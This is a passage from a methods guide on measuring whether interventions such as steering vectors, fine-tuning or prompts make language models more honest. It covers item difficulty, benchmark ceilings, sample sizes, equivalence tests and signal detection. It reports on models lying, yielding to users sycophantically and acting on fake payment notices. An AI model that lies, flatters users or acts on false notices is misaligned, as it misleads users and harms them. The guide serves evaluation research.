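If items also differ in discrimination, the information is *a*²*p*(1 − *p*), so at the same pass rate, an item with a discrimination of 2 gives as much information as four items with a discrimination of 1.

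Grading errors reduce an item's information most when the model is almost always honest on that item. If a grader marks 5% of honest responses as lies, an item loses about 10% of its information when the model is honest half the time, and about 64% when the model is honest 97% of the time.

A trial compares two levels of honesty, so the best items have a difficulty between them. If a researcher expects an intervention to add 1 to the log-odds of passing, the most informative items are those the model passes 38% of the time without the intervention and 62% with it. The test therefore needs items somewhat above the model's current level as well as around it.

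### Piloting items and looking for gaps

Researchers can't reliably judge an item's difficulty by reading it, so they need to pilot it on the target model and on several others, some more honest and some less. Estimates of discrimination are especially unreliable when there are few pilot models. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ran up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They split the models in half, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and re-estimated those items' discrimination in the other. On AdvBench and HarmBench, which test whether models refuse harmful requests, the items kept only 28% and 38% of their discrimination, because their high initial estimates were partly luck. Adding prior assumptions that pull extreme estimates inward raised the figures to 68% and 76%.

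A team with ten pilot models should therefore not select items for high discrimination. Running each item many times per model and fitting a Rasch model is safer, though the resulting difficulties will be approximate because the Rasch model assumes that all items discriminate equally. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected that assumption on all eight benchmarks they tested, and found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each.

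Once the team has estimated the items' difficulties, it can look for stretches of the scale without items. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers two measures for this, after rescaling each benchmark's difficulties to fit between 0 and 1. Mismatch is the average distance that items would have to move to match a chosen distribution, and the maximum gap is the longest stretch with no item.

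They applied both measures to 25 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and other fields, none of them about honesty. Compared with an even spread of difficulty, ten benchmarks had a mismatch of at least 0.10. Eight had a maximum gap of at least 0.10, including HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, at 0.165. They use an even spread as the default when nobody knows where on the scale two models differ. In an honesty trial, the researcher usually knows the target model's level and should concentrate items there.

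Sun and colleagues also prove that if a model improves only within a range of difficulty no wider than the maximum gap, the improvement can be undetectable no matter how many times researchers repeat the test. This could happen with an intervention that works only under moderate pressure. If an intervention raises honesty at every level of pressure, scores on both sides of the gap will rise, and the gap only makes the measurement less precise.

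To fill a gap in difficulty, BenchFill starts with the existing items closest to the middle of the gap. A language model rewrites them, and pilot models of known ability attempt the new versions so that the program can estimate their difficulty. The versions nearest the target become the starting points for the next round. After at most eight rounds, people review the best candidate. On eight benchmarks, adding three items this way reduced the combined length of the three largest gaps by 33% on average, compared with 35% for perfectly placed items. For honesty items, the rewriting should change only the pressure, and each new version needs a separate check that the model still holds the belief.

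Because of the rescaling, a test can have no large gaps and still be far too easy, so the researcher should also compare the item difficulties before rescaling with the target model's level. If the model is at 2 in log-odds and the hardest item is at 0.5, the model will pass even that item 82% of the time.

### Searching for items at a model's limit

Wang and colleagues designed Dynamic Boundary Evaluation to extend a test when a model falls outside its range. It builds each item from a plain request and up to three "skills", which are additions meant to make the request harder. To test resistance to sycophancy, they combined 1,080 factual questions with 47 forms of persuasion, such as appeals to authority.

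In each of four categories, they ran 500 random combinations on nine models and kept those that at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time. For sycophancy, that left 416 items. A new model first answers items chosen from this bank. If its estimated level lies beyond the range of the nine models, a program searches for new combinations and rewards each one according to its pass rate *p*:

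reward = 1 − 2|*p* − 0.5|

An item the model passes half the time scores 1, and one it always or never passes scores 0. The program tends to add skills when items are too easy and remove skills when items are too hard. The nine original models then answer the new items, which places them on the existing scale.

The search found harder items for stronger models. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between a model's level and the average difficulty of the items found for it ranged from 0.90 to 0.97 by category. When Wang and colleagues estimated each item's difficulty using only the eight models that the search had not targeted, the correlation still ranged from 0.82 to 0.97.

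The exact levels are less dependable. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a model from outside the original nine, resisted sycophancy better than any of them. Its estimated level was 2.96 in log-odds when the 50 items added by the search were combined with the whole original bank, but 2.35 when they were combined with only the items the adaptive test had used. The stated standard errors were just 0.02 and 0.04. A difference of 0.6 could easily hide the effect of an intervention or be mistaken for one.

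A failure on these sycophancy items can also have several causes. The questions come mostly from existing tests such as TruthfulQA and MMLU, so the model may lack the correct answer. Some forms of persuasion offer supposed evidence, which might change the model's belief. Anyone who adapts the search to honesty should check that belief before counting a false answer as a lie.

### Choosing items during the test

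Hofmann and colleagues' Fluid Benchmarking method selects items from an existing bank. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the remaining item that is most informative at that level, so stronger models receive harder items.

Hofmann and colleagues tested Fluid Benchmarking on successive pretraining checkpoints of six models. With 50 items per benchmark, their measure of how much scores fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next was 6.5 for Fluid Benchmarking and 19.1 for random selection. The method also selected fewer mislabelled items, with an average of 0.01 per 100-item MMLU test, compared with 0.75 for random selection.

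The result most relevant to ceilings comes from HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Over the last 30% of one model's pretraining, its accuracy on random items stayed level, but its ability estimate from Fluid Benchmarking kept rising because improvement still showed on harder items. However, Hofmann and colleagues point out that all items that none of the 102 calibration models solved receive, in effect, the same maximum difficulty. A model stronger than all 102 would quickly reach those items, which the test could not rank by difficulty. Measuring such a model would require new calibration data, and also new items if it solved the existing ones.

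Adaptive selection helps most when tests are short. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied eight benchmarks. On three of them, estimates of the full score from about ten adaptively chosen items had 18% to 34% less error than estimates from ten random items. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight. If a trial can include several hundred items, adding hard items may therefore help more than choosing items adaptively.

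### Why tests run out of room

Tests often stop separating good models from better ones. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and rated 29 as highly saturated. They call a benchmark stagnated when its data can't separate the best models from one another, and saturated only if those models also score near its ceiling. An honesty test on which the best five models all score around 60% has stagnated, but an intervention could still raise their scores considerably.

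Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the standard error of that gap:

*R* = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error

index = exp(−*R*²)

The index runs from 0 to 1, and the 29 benchmarks scored at least 0.7. It uses the best observed score in place of an independent estimate of the ceiling. Five models that all score around 60% can therefore produce a high index, so some of the 29 benchmarks may be stagnant rather than saturated.

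Larger tests were less saturated, but the formula creates part of that relationship. If the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%, the index is 0.95 for a test with 400 items and 0.78 for one with 10,000, because more items reduce the standard error. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of items with its square root when they calculate the standard error. An ordinary standard error would give the 400-item test an index of 0.38. When they recalculated with ordinary standard errors, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation band out of five, so the count of 29 depends heavily on the formula.

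Private test sets gave no measurable protection, but only four of the benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. It also found no meaningful difference between the 31 open-ended and 28 closed-ended benchmarks, and this evidence is stronger because both groups are larger. Keeping items private makes them harder to train on but not harder to answer honestly, and the best score on MASK's private items has already passed 96%.

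### Errors that create or hide gains

Choosing items because one model failed them virtually guarantees some apparent improvement on a retest, as sorting items by difficulty does. Lies may be especially likely to disappear. When Yuan and colleagues sampled more answers to the same dilemmas, a large share of the deceptive choices became honest, while honest choices seldom changed.

Selecting on repeated runs reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model lies 1% of the time on each of 900 items and half the time on each of another 100. If researchers run every item eight times and keep those on which the model lies at least four times, they will select about 64 items, nearly all from the group of 100. But the model lied in 61% of the selection runs on these items and would lie in only 50% of new ones. Researchers therefore need fresh runs both with and without the intervention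 after choosing the items.

Another error is to put different traits on one difficulty scale. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single trait explained 47% of the variation in the models' estimated abilities across their eight benchmarks, while three traits explained 77%. They call the three traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but caution that the data can't clearly establish whether there are two or three. Truthfulness and refusal strictness were almost uncorrelated (0.01). Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful. If a test combined these items, its difficulty scale would have no clear meaning, because a change that made some items easier would make others harder.

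Honesty items can have the same problem. One model may lie when instructed to but keep its answer when a user disagrees, while another does the reverse, so neither kind of item is harder in general. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes separate items for each disposition, such as giving up a correct answer under social pressure or inventing abilities the model lacks. Researchers can estimate difficulties for each kind separately and combine them only if the items keep roughly the same order of difficulty across the pilot models. Even a single label may cover more than one trait. Of the four categories that Wang and colleagues tested, sycophancy fitted a single scale worst.

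Comparing the two arms of a trial (the model with and without the intervention) on different items is also an error unless the items have been calibrated. If the treated model gets items that are 0.5 harder in log-odds, its pass rate won't show a real gain of 0.5. An adaptive test can cause this because it gives each arm items that the model should pass about half the time, so both pass rates may end up near 50% even if the intervention worked.

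The simplest solution is to choose the items in separate baseline runs and then give the whole set to both arms. If the arms must get different items, researchers should compare estimated honesty levels instead of pass rates. Errors in the estimated item difficulties then matter more, because they no longer affect both arms equally.

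## Analysing the trial and wording the verdict

After choosing the items, a researcher runs the model on them with and without the intervention and interprets the difference in scores. The researcher should fix the number of items and the smallest gain worth having before the first run, because someone who has seen the scores can choose a threshold that gives the result they want.

### How many items to run

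Suppose the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.5 in log-odds, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if the intervention does nothing. If each arm answers its own set of items once, the number of items per arm is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the pass rates without and with the intervention, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a more general version of the formula.

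| Baseline | After the shift | Items per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.2% | 254 |
| 90% | 93.7% | 862 |
| 97% | 98.2% | 2,758 |

Pass rates near 100% vary less from run to run, but the gain to be detected shrinks much faster, so the trial needs more items. Grading faults raise that number further. If they lower the effective ceiling to 98%, detecting the shift in the last row takes about 5,090 items per arm.

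Giving both arms the same items reduces these numbers, because the researcher can ignore every item on which the arms agree. Let *d* be the share of items that one arm passes and the other fails. The smallest gain that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting is then about

2.8 × √(*d* / *n*)

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, shows how much *d* matters. In some of its comparisons, the arms disagreed on only 2.5% to 7.5% of items. A 3.0-point gain in that setting was stronger evidence than a 3.5-point gain on the same number of items between arms that disagreed more often.

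At a 90% baseline, arms that answer independently disagree on about 15% of items. If a pilot finds that the trial's arms disagree on only 6%, about 350 shared items are enough to detect the shift. At a 97% baseline with 2% disagreement, the trial needs about 1,170 shared items.

Pairing works because items vary in difficulty and both arms include the same items. It doesn't reduce the randomness in a model's sampled answers, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls prediction noise, but running each item several times does. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

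Both arms should run at the sampling temperature that users will get. Setting it to zero removes the randomness, because the model then always gives its most likely answer, but Miller advises against this, and in an honesty trial it can create a ceiling. If one word decides each answer and the model is honest 60% of the time on every item, it scores 100% at temperature zero. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) also found across 168,000 trials that temperature changed both how well three models told correct from incorrect answers and how cautiously they responded.

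### Related items and repeated runs

Suppose a team writes 100 scenarios and makes five versions of each. If the intervention tends to help on all five versions or on none, the 500 items provide little more information than 100 would. The simplest remedy is to average the difference between the arms within each scenario and calculate the standard error from the 100 averages. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping gave a standard error three times the ordinary one. A test would need nine times as many questions to offset that increase.

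Repeated runs of one item form a group in the same way. With *m* runs per item, the total number of runs is worth only

total runs / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same item. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) tested AI editing on 36 programming tasks with 13 runs each. The divisor ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 across models and measures, so 468 paired runs were worth between 38 and 195 independent ones.

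Mistakes of this kind seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The method it adapts includes a check that compares two samples from the same unmodified model. If a test with a nominal 5% error rate finds a difference in many more than 5% of such comparisons, its error bars are too narrow.

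### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

A small trial of a useful intervention would often produce a p-value of 0.30, so that value does not show that an intervention is useless. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes equivalence testing as the remedy. Before seeing any data, the researcher names the smallest effect that would matter and justifies it on practical grounds. The effect counts as negligible if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely between minus and plus that value. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each end serves as a separate test at the 5% level. For the narrower claim that an intervention brings no useful gain, only the upper end matters.

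The scale of an equivalence limit matters as much as its value. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a limit of 5 percentage points to test whether eight models near the ceiling of its test were equivalent. That limit was sensible because the gap to the next group of models was 30 to 48 points. In an honesty trial with a baseline of 97%, the same limit would be useless, because removing every lie would add only 3 points and a perfect intervention would count as equivalent to no intervention.

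Suppose such a trial has 1,000 shared items. With the intervention, the model passes 11 items it failed before and fails 9 it passed before. The gain is 0.2 percentage points, with a 90% interval from about −0.5 to 0.9. Although this interval is narrow, a gain of 0.9 points would remove nearly a third of the model's remaining lies. If the researcher had decided beforehand that removing a fifth of them would be useful, the trial has not ruled out a useful effect.

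*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for the number of shared items an equivalence test needs, where *m* is now the smallest effect that matters:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × *d* / *m*²

With disagreement on 2% of items and *m* at 1 point, the formula gives about 1,240 items. It assumes that the true difference is zero, and any real difference raises the number. The formula is correct for ruling out a gain alone. The paper uses it to rule out both a gain and a loss with 80% power, but the power is then closer to 60%, because the estimate can fall too far from zero in either direction. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 restores 80% power and raises the number to about 1,710.

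If nobody set a smallest useful effect in advance, the interval still excludes some effects, but it does not justify a claim of equivalence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls the limits of such an interval "exclusion bounds" and treats a wide one, ±0.427, as inconclusive. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) reports a difference of 0.009 on a test that could reliably detect only differences of about 0.033 or more, and concludes that the data fit a small true effect at least as well as no effect.

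### Random vectors and placebo training

If the score does rise, the researcher still has to show that the intended part of the intervention raised it. For steering, the usual control is a random vector of the same length. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from going along with users' mistakes. Like Sadeghi and Becker, they compared vectors with equal side effects on unrelated text, rather than vectors of equal length. Their 320 random vectors had on average 26.5% of the real vector's effect, and none had as large an effect.

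A single random vector is too few, because with *k* random vectors the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*k* + 1). A test at the 5% level therefore needs at least 19.

Random vectors are also a weak control, because in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly all of them are almost perpendicular to the vector under test. Luo and colleagues tried other directions, and those with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the real vector (1 would mean the same direction) had 73% of its effect. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared vectors of equal length on a different kind of task. In Llama, only the intended vector had much effect. In Qwen, the intended vector scored 0.54 and a random one 0.18, but three other structured vectors scored between 0.61 and 0.67. Comparing the Qwen vector only with the random one would have made its effect look specific.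 An honesty trial should therefore include vectors built for unrelated traits, such as formality.

For fine-tuning, the equivalent control is placebo training, which uses the same amount of data in the same format but leaves out the ingredient that is supposed to work. In the forum experiment, false training labels served as the placebo, and the model's answers moved about 14 points away from the Chinese government's framing whether the labels were true or false. A team that had trained only on true labels would probably have attributed the shift to the labels being true.

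A placebo can have effects of its own, so the choice of comparison matters. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse requests based on false notices, such as fake payment demands. On 204 attacks adapted from real ones, the trained model took the harmful action in 27% of cases and the untrained model in 78%. The placebo control, a model trained only on genuine notices, did so in 97%, presumably because all its examples rewarded acting. The training therefore lowered the rate of harmful action by about 50 points compared with the untrained model and by 70 compared with the control. The comparison with the untrained model is more useful for deciding whether to use the method, while the comparison with the control isolates what the false notices contributed.

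### Better judgement or a readier "false"

An intervention can raise a score on false statements just by making the model call more statements false. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, separates this from a real improvement in telling true from false. Let *H* be the share of false statements that the model calls false, and *F* the share of true statements that it wrongly calls false. Then

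sensitivity *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a proportion to a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. A higher *d*′ means that the model separates true from false better. A positive *c* means that it is reluctant to say "false".

| Model | *H* | *F* | *d*′ | *c* | Accuracy if half are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
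| Baseline | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 | 75% |
| Says "false" more readily | 80% | 24% | 1.55 | −0.07 | 78% |
| Separates true from false better | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 85% |

On a test with only false statements, both changed models would gain 20 points. Saying "false" more readily gains 3 points even on the balanced test, because the baseline model said it too rarely.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, measured sensitivity and criterion for a different decision, whether a model should act. For example, models had to decide whether to use a humidifier in a room that was either very dry or dangerously wet. The researchers also steered five models toward acting and tested them on tool-use decisions. Steering raised Mistral-Small-24B's rate of tool calls from 37% to 55% and lowered its criterion from 0.39 to −0.13, but its accuracy fell by 3 points.

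The researchers then trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves. In all four, the criterion moved toward acting and sensitivity did not change significantly. An equivalence test limited any change in sensitivity to a narrow range for two models but was inconclusive for the other two. Sensitivity stayed stable partly because the researchers chose steering strengths that kept it close to its original value. They also built the vector from the models' yes and no answers, so a vector built from honest and dishonest text might behave differently. Still, the study shows that a criterion can move a long way by itself, and that accuracy then rises or falls depending on where the model started.

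A model's criterion can partly reflect a preference for a particular word. Dong and colleagues also asked reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, and found that four of 16 models were mainly inclined to say "No". An honesty trial can check for this by asking both "Is this true?" and "Is this false?"

A score can even rise while judgement gets worse. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), steering a model toward fear improved its overall score for spotting unsafe buildings, but its ability to tell unsafe buildings from safe ones (*d*′) fell from 1.52 to 1.03. The unsteered model had rarely called a building unsafe, although 37 of the 65 in the test were, so calling more buildings unsafe was enough to raise the score.

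The same problem has arisen in research on people. Bad News is an online game meant to teach players to recognise misinformation. Early studies found that players trusted false headlines less after playing it. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, describe a reanalysis in which the game made players more sceptical of all headlines in most experiments but improved their discrimination between true and false ones in only two. In one of those two, ratings of the true headlines were already near the ceiling. Players who had only become more sceptical may still have accepted these familiar headlines, which would look like better discrimination.

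The other experiment used different headlines before and after the game without swapping them between participants. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated it with 150 people, this time swapping the headlines, and found no significant change in discrimination or scepticism.

Post-training can also change sensitivity, so the researcher needs to measure sensitivity separately for each model. Laubrock's *Represented but misread* (2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training lowered the *d*′ of the models' answers by 0.34 on average when they judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. But it repaired the answers of several base models when the task was to judge whether negated statements were true. Those base models had represented the relevant information without using it.

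### Side effects of resisting the user

Some honesty interventions teach a model to hold its position when a user objects. A model should do that if the user merely insists, but should change its mind if the user supplies good evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested both behaviours in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A simulated user pushed back without evidence if the model's first answer was right, and supplied a note supporting the correct answer if it was wrong.

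Training models to resist pressure often made them less responsive to evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, it cut the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B gave up correct answers by 33 points. A conventional sycophancy test would have recorded this improvement but missed the drop in how often the model corrected wrong answers, which was 54 points when the evidence came as a reference note and 49 when it came as the user's own claim.

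Training against pressure does not always make a model less responsive to evidence. On questions about obscure people and things, it made Llama-3.1-8B yield to pressure 42 points less and respond to evidence about 10 points more. Training for both aims at once improved both on three of four datasets for that model, but on only one for Qwen3-8B. The paper counts a trade-off on three of four datasets for each of the other three models trained only against pressure, but some of these are drops of only 1 to 3 points, which could be noise.

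Qwen3-8B's results also show why it is important to check headroom. Training against pressure failed to reduce the model's yielding on any dataset. On two of them, it gave up a correct answer only 4% and 6% of the time before training, so there was little to reduce. On the fact-checking dataset, it did so 36% of the time, so a lack of headroom can't explain the failure there.

Luo and colleagues ran a simpler check by giving the steered model each fact twice, once with a user who was wrong and once with a user who was right. Steering improved the score when the user was wrong in all four combinations of model and scoring method. But in three of them it lowered the score when the user was right, which suggests that the vector made the model contradict users whether or not they were right.

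General caution is another possible side effect. When Kanaan and colleagues warned Gemini-3.6-Flash about misinformation, the rate at which it acted on false notices fell from 29% to 7%, but the rate for genuine notices also fell, from 89% to 48%. If acting on a genuine notice counts as a hit and acting on a false one as a false alarm, *d*′ fell from 1.78 to 1.43. The warning made the model less willing to act, but there is no sign that its actions distinguished genuine notices from false ones any better.

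A model can also improve its score by not answering. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) examined a steering method that lowered a measure of stereotyping. On questions about age with no clear answer, the share of "unknown" responses rose appropriately, from 2.1% to 34.8%, but it also rose from 0% to 9.4% on questions that the text did answer. An honesty trial likewise needs to report non-answers separately for questions the model could and could not have answered, especially on MASK, which counts evasion as not lying.

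### What to report

The table gives the figures a reader needs to judge a result, using three invented trials of a steering vector. The positive control in each trial is an honesty prompt that has worked on the same model elsewhere. Trials A and C have 1,000 shared items, and trial B has 500. All intervals are 90%.

| | Trial A | Trial B | Trial C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 96% | 70% |
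| Effective ceiling | 97% | 98% | 97% |
| Headroom | 17 points | 2 points | 27 points |
| Smallest useful gain, set beforehand | 4 points | 0.5 points | 4 points |
| Gain from the positive control | 9.0 (7.0 to 11.0) | 0.6 (−0.5 to 1.7) | 9.0 (6.9 to 11.1) |
| Gain from steering, in points | 0.6 (−1.0 to 2.2) | 0.4 (−0.6 to 1.4) | 8.0 (6.0 to 10.0) |
| Gain from steering, as a share of headroom | 4% (−6% to 13%) | 20% (−32% to 72%) | 30% (22% to 37%) |
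| Evasive answers, before and after | 12%, 13% | 20%, 20% | 15%, 15% |

The report should also list the model, the layers and strengths tried, and the results of the placebo or random-vector control. The verdict should cover only those conditions.

Trial A supports a verdict of no useful effect:

> At the layers and strengths we tried, steering had no useful effect on this model's honesty. The interval excludes the 4-point gain we had set as the smallest worth having. An honesty prompt raised the score by 9 points on the same items, so the test was able to detect an improvement.

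In trial B, the test was unable to tell:

> This test could not show whether steering makes the model more honest. The baseline was only 2 points below the effective ceiling, and the result is compatible with a slight loss or with the removal of 72% of the remaining lies. An honesty prompt did not clearly raise the score either.

Trial C found an effect, but the simpler method did as well. The wording needs a direct comparison between the two methods on the same items:

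> Steering made the model more honest, raising its score by 8 points with no increase in evasion. It was no better than an honesty prompt, which scored 1 point higher. The interval for steering's advantage over the prompt (−2.8 to 0.8 points) excludes the 2-point advantage we had decided beforehand would justify the extra work.
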